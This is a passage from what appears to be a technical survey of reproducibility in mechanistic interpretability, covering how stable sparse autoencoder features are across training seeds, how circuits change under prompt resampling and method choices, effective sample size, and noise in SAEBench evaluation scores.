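Low agreement between runs does not necessarily mean that an SAE has failed. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones. On the same scale, the learned features matched the true ones at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare capacity, several learned features can be good matches for one true feature, and each run keeps a different selection. When the SAEs had only 80 features for 800 true ones, the match with the true features was 0.75 and the agreement between runs was 0.60. On a real model, a user would see only the agreement between runs, which would not show whether the dictionary was too large or too small.

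Researchers also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above ReLU. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same order for the vision model DINOv2, with PW-MCC-style scores of 0.88 for TopK, 0.75 for ReLU and 0.67 for Matryoshka. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, though at similar sparsity their ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). Different numbers of dead features may partly explain the disagreement, since dead features would not be expected to match across training runs.

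### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two runs can show that a feature failed to reappear once, but not how often it would. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then took one run as the anchor and estimated a *reappearance probability* for each of its features:

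$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a feature at cosine similarity} \ge 0.7 \text{ to feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer).

Stable and unstable features responded to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable and 32% of stable descriptions. For example, an unstable feature might respond to words starting with "Tro", and a stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

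Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by switching off randomly chosen features and measuring the effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features in one condition for every stable feature in the other. This more than made up for the difference, since four unstable features have a combined activation rate of 0.72%. Removing the unstable features still did little damage, while removing the stable ones caused a much larger drop in explained variance and a larger rise in loss.

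More training reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The researchers also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most features did not reappear, although their descriptions could still score highly. Retraining therefore revealed a problem that the description scores would not have shown, at least for this model.

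### When different features span the same space

Gerasimov and colleagues found structure in the unstable features. The effective rank of their directions was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. Unstable features also occupied a similar space from run to run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features almost as well as that other run's own main directions did.

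A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2)$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different sets is 0.67, so no feature reappears at a threshold of 0.7.

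Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They drew 80 true features in general directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs found a similar plane each time. Crowding many features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to cause instability, though some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

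Whether the alarm is false depends on what the user reports, as it did with the painkiller model, whose chains disagreed only about which outer compartment was which. A user who reports only that a region of the activation space handles word fragments can ignore the disagreement. But the alarm is justified if the user names an individual feature in that region, because another run would have divided the region differently.

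### Important features that rarely recur

Gerasimov and colleagues sampled features at random within each group, but researchers often select the features with the largest effect on the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another training run, compared with 47–63% of all features.

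They trace this to a few activation values so large that nearly all the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strengths, so it doesn't favor one way of building that component over another. For example, an SAE can reconstruct a vector of length 10 along the component with one aligned feature of strength 10, or with two features of strength 10 that lie at 60 degrees to it on opposite sides. Each of the two contributes 5 along the component, and their sideways parts, of length 8.7 each, cancel out. Removing either feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, so each looks very important even though another run would have used a different pair.

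A penalty on the total strength should favour the single feature, since 10 is less than 20. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with hardly any change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards also raised this recurrence, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The component can also make reconstruction look much better than it is. One SAE explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but left a third of the variance outside that component unexplained.

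These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. The features that build the dominant component were only about 1% of live features, and across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur. But someone who studies only the features ranked most important may be studying the least reproducible ones in the dictionary. The problem also varies by model, and in Gemma 2, where the component is less dominant, about 90% of the top 50 features recurred.

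### How many reruns a claim needs

Few users can train 96 SAEs. If a feature has a true reappearance probability $p$, the chance that it reappears in all of $N$ independent reruns is $p^N$. For $p = 0.75$ and four reruns,

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

A user who keeps only features found in all four reruns would therefore discard this one about two times in three, and a different set of four could reverse the decision.

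Recurrence in every one of a few reruns is also weak evidence that a feature is highly stable. If a feature recurs in all $N$ reruns, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its recurrence probability $p$ is $0.05^{1/N}$. With four reruns, this is 0.47, so the feature might recur only about half the time. Raising the limit to at least 0.95 requires 59 reruns, with the feature recurring in all of them.

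Relying on a few reruns is less misleading when most features reappear either almost always or almost never, as on GPT-2. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate an SAE's overall consistency, because that average pools thousands of features, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often a particular feature reappears.

### Agreement by chance or by construction

Even random dictionaries agree to some extent. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The best match among 16,384 random candidates is typically about four standard deviations above zero, so nearest-neighbour matching between two random dictionaries gives an average similarity of about 0.14. Random directions would practically never count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, which is 19 standard deviations above zero.

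High similarity scores are much more likely to arise by chance when there are few dimensions. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 true features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 for recovery, while an ordinary ReLU SAE scored 0.63. But among 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest to a given feature typically has a similarity of nearly 0.7, ignoring sign. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat, but the ReLU SAE's score may still be little better than chance.

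*Null-calibrated agreement* divides the observed similarity by the value expected from random dictionaries. Liu's ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives that value from the distribution of the largest of many random similarities, and the formula matched simulations to within 0.03%. For SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). But agreement between the TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value.

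Someone who stopped training when reconstruction error levelled off could therefore end up with largely arbitrary features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from an ICML 2026 workshop, describes an extreme case. With limited compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement about when features were active and what they did improved more slowly. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction together with null-calibrated decoder agreement, agreement between activations on new data, and a test against known features or a practical task.

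Agreement can also be high for the wrong reason. Liu found that resampling dead features raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without resampling, so measuring agreement only at epoch 10 would have been misleading.

A more basic mistake is to start every run with the same decoder. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder direction as a weighted average of representative activations, and earlier work had reported that they were unusually stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs in that comparison had all begun with identical decoders, so they agreed perfectly before training started. With random starting points, the average distance from an archetypal SAE feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run (1 minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK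 SAEs.

SAE runs that start close together, like chains that start close together, can end up similar without having converged. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because only runs that start apart and move together provide evidence of convergence. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its published Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain some of the similarity that other researchers had found between SAEs on adjacent layers.

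An offset shared by all the activations can inflate agreement too. In Pythia-160M, the representative activations had an average similarity of 0.36 to one another, which fell to 0.002 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean.

### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. The experiments used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which represent an image as a set of tokens. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then did the same with the matched feature from another seed to obtain $\delta'$. The output error, summed over a set of images, is

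$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the second change points the same way as the first but is half as large, $\epsilon$ is exactly 0.25.

Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings:

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
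| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

In one control, the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed while the rest trained, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another, Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, and again no pair passed. The passes are therefore very unlikely to be accidental, but the share of pairs that pass varies so much between settings that it is a poor guide to other models. The setting with the lowest share also had by far the densest SAEs, with 552 features active per token.

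Running the rest of the model for every removal is slow, so Li also compared what the two features add at the layer itself. If the decoder directions have length 1, expanding the squared difference gives

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first's. Suppose the features are equally strong overall ($r = 1$) and have nearly the same direction ($c = 0.95$):

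- If they are active on much the same tokens, with $\rho = 0.95$, the layer error is $2 - 2(0.95)(0.95) \approx 0.20$, and the pair passes.
- If they overlap less, with $\rho = 0.6$, it is $2 - 2(0.95)(0.6) = 0.86$, and the pair fails.

The formula also shows that the usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. With $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Most studies of seed dependence count such features as the same, but they are not interchangeable at the layer. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with decoder and encoder similarities both above 0.7 failed the output test.

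In each setting, the layer error wrongly predicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the decoder and encoder directions. On DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error added 0.01 seconds per pair and the output test added 1.08 seconds, so Li suggests screening with the layer error and saving the output test for edits whose final effect matters. The layer error cannot fully replace the output test because later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it.

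### What agreement between seeds can establish

None of these scores is a form of R-hat, and seeds are only analogous to chains. Independent starting weights correspond to dispersed starting points, and further training corresponds to longer chains. The random dictionary partly replaces the missing within-run variation by giving the agreement score a lower reference point, but it doesn't provide an upper one. R-hat approaches 1 when chains have converged, whereas SAEs that had recovered the true features well in a synthetic test agreed at only 0.77. A PW-MCC of 0.80 therefore has no fixed meaning across dictionary sizes and models, and similarity thresholds such as 0.7 are conventions without known false alarm rates.

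If a feature recurs in runs that started independently, it probably does not depend on the initial weights. But it may still reflect an error that all the runs share. An overly strict sparsity target rewards mixed directions in every run, and absorption reduces the number of active features whatever the seed. Principal component analysis involves no random choices, so it finds the same directions every time, whether or not they are the model's features.

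The workshop version of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a practical filter for faithful features, but Song and colleagues warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. Filtering for stability also discards rare features disproportionately, because they recur least. Song and colleagues note that an analysis restricted to stable features could therefore overlook features for low-resource languages, minority groups or infrequent behaviours.

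## How much do circuits and explanations change when the examples change?

Researchers usually retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed on the same text, so the comparison cannot show whether a finding depends on the particular examples. In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the effective sample size measures how much independent evidence supports an estimate. The amount of independent evidence also matters in circuit discovery, which uses noisy measurements on a limited set of prompts to decide whether each connection in the network belongs in the circuit.

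### Activation patching

Most circuit discovery methods build on *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input and measures how the output changes. Take the prompt "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which a good model continues with "Anna". A corrupted version has "Paul" in place of the second "Tom", so the text no longer favours Anna over Tom. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

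1. Run it on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but give one component or connection the value it had in the corrupted run.

Let $Y$ measure the behaviour, for instance the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". The importance of connection $e$ for the clean prompt $x$ is

$$S(e) = Y\big(x,\,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x,\,M_e(x)\big)$$

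where $M_e$ is the signal that the connection carries. If $Y$ is 3.0 normally and 1.8 with the patch, the score is −1.2. Patching in this direction tests whether the connection is necessary. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so scoring all of them on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) approximates all the scores at once. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in signal between the two prompts by the gradient of $Y$ with respect to that signal. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

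### How small noise becomes a different circuit

Each score applies to one prompt. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat these averages as estimates with sampling error. When they computed exact scores on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they approximated the scores with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

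If the standard deviation of a connection's score is half its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. This is precise enough to tell an important connection from an irrelevant one, but not to rank two similar ones. Suppose two connections have true averages of 1.00 and 0.98, their scores vary independently, and the circuit can include only one. With 100 prompts, the circuit would include the weaker connection about 39% of the time. It would take about 5,000 prompts to make the difference twice its standard error.

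Because of the cut-off, a 2% difference in importance can determine whether a connection is in the circuit. Many procedures then delete connections that no longer lead anywhere, so losing one connection can remove others.

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1,E_2) = \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

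Two circuits of 20 connections that have 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

### A hundred resamples of the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested three tasks. Indirect object identification is the task with Anna and Tom. In subject–verb agreement, the verb must match its noun in number. In Greater-Than, the model must complete text such as "The siege lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

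For each combination, they created 100 *bootstrap* datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They reran the whole discovery procedure on each dataset, and also on newly generated and paraphrased prompts. The average overlap between pairs of circuits was:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
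|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
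| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

GPT-2 small's perfect scores are uninformative because its agreement circuit had only one connection. Across the five combinations that had all three tests, overlap averaged 0.43 for bootstrap datasets, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Surprisingly, the bootstrap datasets gave the least stable circuits. In principle, these datasets should vary about as much as new samples of the same size, so the conditions may have differed in other ways. On the indirect object task, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and 15% in the test with new prompts. Low overlap among circuits that mostly fail is weak evidence about circuits that work. But on Greater-Than, the bootstrap circuits for both Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on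 only 21% of prompts, and their overlap was still low.

Changing the method could matter more than changing the prompts. In one comparison on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues ran two variants of EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One replaced activations with their averages and summed the scores over prompts. The other took replacement activations from corrupted prompts and used the median score. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but shared only three connections.

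The researchers also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The circuits for GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most variable at a strength of about 0.2. A connection that matters for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one, so part of this change comes from measuring something different at each strength rather than from error.

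Still, the circuits varied only within a small set of connections. The researchers found 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small using many different settings, and together these circuits included only 464 of the 32,491 connections. The most common connection was in 92% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Small circuits can fall below this minimum when they differ in a single connection. For example, two six-connection circuits that share five connections have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

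### How much of the instability comes from the method and the wording

Some of the noise comes from the approximation and is therefore avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to how EAP-IG combines its gradients. Divide the path from the corrupted input to the clean one into $K$ steps, and let $a_k$ be one component of a connection's signal after step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient there. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the signal by the average gradient. The alternative, called CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

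$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Suppose a signal rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and by 9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 3, which is also the CEAP score. The EAP-IG score is the total rise times the average gradient, or $10 \times 1.5 = 15$. This is too high because it applies the first step's gradient to the second step's rise, which had no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, but EAP-IG can rank them wrongly.

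They compared the methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Neither method was consistently more faithful, so CEAP's stability did not come from choosing the same irrelevant connections every time.

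Some variation between circuits comes from differences between the prompts, which a better approximation cannot remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits look much more stable under paraphrasing in the results of Méloux and colleagues, but those circuits are averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts.

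Using a circuit from one template on another can even reverse the model's preference. One prompt began "The senators like to watch television shows and", which calls for a plural verb. Another began "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb to match "parent". On the second prompt, the full model favored singular verbs by 12 percentage points in probability, but with the circuit from the first prompt it favored plural verbs by 22 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. A more modest conclusion is that a circuit's description should include the templates used to find it.

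Faithfulness scores also vary greatly from prompt to prompt, but Wu and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless. They define faithfulness as the change in $Y$ that the circuit reproduces when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one, divided by the full model's change. If the full model's change is 0.50 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.40, the ratio is 0.8. If the full model's change is 0.01 on another prompt and the circuit's is 0.11, the ratio is 11, although the circuit is off by 0.10 both times. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to add up the changes over all prompts before dividing, but this lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In this example both totals are 0.51, so the ratio is 1 even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts.

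### Counting independent examples

The calculation that called for 5,000 prompts assumed that the prompts were independent. Prompts from one template are not, and neither are tokens from one document, which share a topic, an author and a style. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each neighbourhood. Their formula for $D$ groups of $m$ observations each is

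$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{D\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. With 100 documents of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 20.8, so 10,000 tokens are worth about 480 independent ones. If a probe is right on 80% of these tokens, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points. A user who treated the tokens as independent would report 0.4.

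Using longer documents hardly helps, because the effective number of tokens from 100 documents cannot exceed $D/\rho$, which is 500 here. Taking 10 tokens from each of 1,000 documents gives the same 10,000 tokens but an effective number of about 3,600. The same calculation applies to prompts, with templates in place of documents. If 1,000 prompts come equally from 10 templates and the correlation within a template is 0.3, their effective number is about 33.

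$\rho$ must be the correlation of the quantity the user averages, such as whether the probe is right or how important a connection is, so the same text can have a different effective size for each analysis. Using a single $\rho$ is also a simplification, because neighbouring tokens tend to be more alike than distant ones. A user can avoid estimating $\rho$ by bootstrapping whole documents or templates instead of single tokens or prompts.

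The same reasoning applies to comparisons between circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) compared the circuits from 7,561 analyses of the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. These circuits form 28.6 million pairs, and each analysis appears in 7,560 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Mahale therefore calculated the confidence intervals by resampling analyses rather than pairs.

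### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. Large networks often contain several routes that can each produce the same behaviour, like the nodes $A$ and $B$ that both copied the input in the small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In language models, researchers have seen backup attention heads contribute more when important ones are switched off, which they call the *hydra effect*. A search that removes one connection at a time can drop either of two redundant routes but must then keep the other, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it drops.

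Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such circuits do the same job in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" they should predict D. The researchers ran the discovery method three times for each range of word frequencies, with new words and sequences each time. Average overlap between circuits for the same range fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

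Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency range looked specialised, but adding them helped the other ranges almost as much. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five sets of prompts were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, the same tests did detect a difference. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. *CIRCUS* (2026) similarly compares results across analysis settings, and sorts connections into core, contingent or noise by how often they appear.

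Mahale disputes that unstable circuits are versions of one mechanism. Mahale's 7,561 analyses used settings from published software and varied the search method, the type of patching, the faithfulness measure and other choices. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. 41% of the analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and a widely distributed circuit, and 28% to late layers and a sparse one.

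Mahale checked whether the circuits were right on the same prompts. Pairs agreed 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of them did not perform the task. Kappa was also low among the most accurate circuits, but two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts and make unrelated mistakes have a kappa of 0 even though they agree on 90.5% of prompts. The low kappa shows that the accurate circuits make different mistakes, but their many shared successes could still come from the same mechanism.

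Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the prompts and chose circuits that retained most of the model's accuracy, whereas Mahale varied the whole analysis. Circuits found by one method could therefore be interchangeable across prompts even if different methods locate the computation in different places.

The disagreement matters more for some uses of a circuit than for others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) combines the SAE features in a circuit into vectors that change a model's behaviour. When the examples changed, the circuits overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Someone who only applies the vectors can largely ignore the instability, but it is a problem for anyone who names a particular connection as the cause of a behaviour.

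### When a successful patch is misleading

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation, leaving the rest unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 finding by Makelov and colleagues that this can create an illusion by activating an alternative pathway. For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first, $a$, is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use $b$, but it is 0 for every ordinary input, so its route to the output is dormant.

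Now patch a singular prompt with a plural one along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activations are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and copying only their diagonal component gives

$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The patch changes $b$ from 0 to 1, so the output may switch to a plural verb. A researcher might conclude that the model stores grammatical number along the diagonal, although it never uses $b$ on ordinary text. Replacing the whole activation with $(1,0)$ exposes the problem, because $b$ stays at 0 and the output does not change.

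But a direction can include an unused component without being an illusion. If $b$ also changed from −1 to 1 between singular and plural nouns, the same patch would produce $(1,1)$, an ordinary activation for a plural noun, and the effect on the output would be genuine. So the user has to check whether the model also produces the patched activation without patching.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

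A hypothesis test checks whether a circuit performs better than it would if the search had found nothing special. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit did better than all 100, which gives each a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, by the formula for tests against random networks. But the random sets were easy to beat because they did not have to form connected paths. Passing the test is evidence that a circuit captures something relevant. Since 75 different circuits passed, it is not evidence that any one of them is the only circuit that does so.

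Stricter tests check that the circuit can produce the behaviour alone and that the rest of the network cannot. Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests for a given circuit in 2024, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail when tested on both conditions. The result also depends on what counts as outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the connections common to all five sets of prompts, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

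Comparing a task's circuit with another task's circuit is a more demanding test than comparing it with a random one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples per task. Circuits made up of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks were very stable. With EAP-IG, components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits were stable largely because they contained the same general-purpose blocks regardless of the task.

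Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but in the median example, recurring neurons made up only 4% of the circuit. Changing the attribution method changed the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and another attribution method had an average overlap of 0.23 on the same task when the circuits consisted of whole components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

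## Are the scores used as checks themselves reliable?

The scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also fail silently. A noisy score can rank the worse of two SAEs higher by chance, and a score that measures the wrong thing can rank it higher every time.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, released it with eight evaluations and a way to compare more than 200 SAEs. Chanin asks five things of a score:

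1. It rises with the true quality of the SAE, wherever that is known.
2. It rises during training.
3. It hardly changes when the user evaluates the same SAE again with a different seed.
4. It differs between SAEs by much more than it jitters from one training checkpoint to the next.
5. It ranks SAEs in the same order when the user changes a setting that should not matter.

The audit covered six evaluations:

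- *Sparse probing* measures how well a few features predict a labelled concept, using five datasets.
- *sae-probes* measures the same thing with 113 datasets and more careful training of the probes.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased probe, for instance one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most related to gender are switched off.
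- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the features that matter most to a probe for one profession, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than probes for other professions.
- *RAVEL* edits features to change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and measures whether that attribute changes while others stay the same.
- *Automated interpretation* measures how well written descriptions predict where features are active.

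### The smallest difference worth believing

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different seeds on one SAE with about 65,000 features, from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Any variation in the results was therefore noise. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranged from 0.2% to 23% in the main results. Some of them were:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Minimum reliable difference |
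|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL "disentangle" | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

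With ten features, its standard setting, TPP was even noisier, at 39%.

The coefficient of variation makes accuracy scores look steadier than they are, because it divides the standard deviation by a mean that includes the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task. Sparse probing with one feature scored 0.222 above chance, and its standard deviation was 4% of that 0.222.

The *minimum reliable difference* in the last column is the gap that two SAEs must show, with one evaluation each, before a user can be 95% confident that their true scores differ. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, the multiplier comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

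$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with 500 features, $s$ is 0.022, so the minimum gap needed to distinguish two SAEs is 0.086. If one SAE scores 0.35 and another 0.42, the gap of 0.07 could easily be noise. Averaging five evaluations of each SAE reduces the minimum to about 0.032 by the paper's formula, although the multiplier in its appendix gives 0.022.

A low standard deviation can also hide instability. In Chanin's results, RAVEL's "disentangle" score matches the average of two other scores, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for preserving the rest. Those two scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001. The two scores must have moved in opposite directions from run to run, so their average barely changed even though the effect of the edits did.

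The minimum reliable difference accounts only for noise in the evaluation. A larger gap is evidence that two particular SAEs differ, but retraining either one with a new seed might reverse their ranking.

### Scores that fall as the SAE trains

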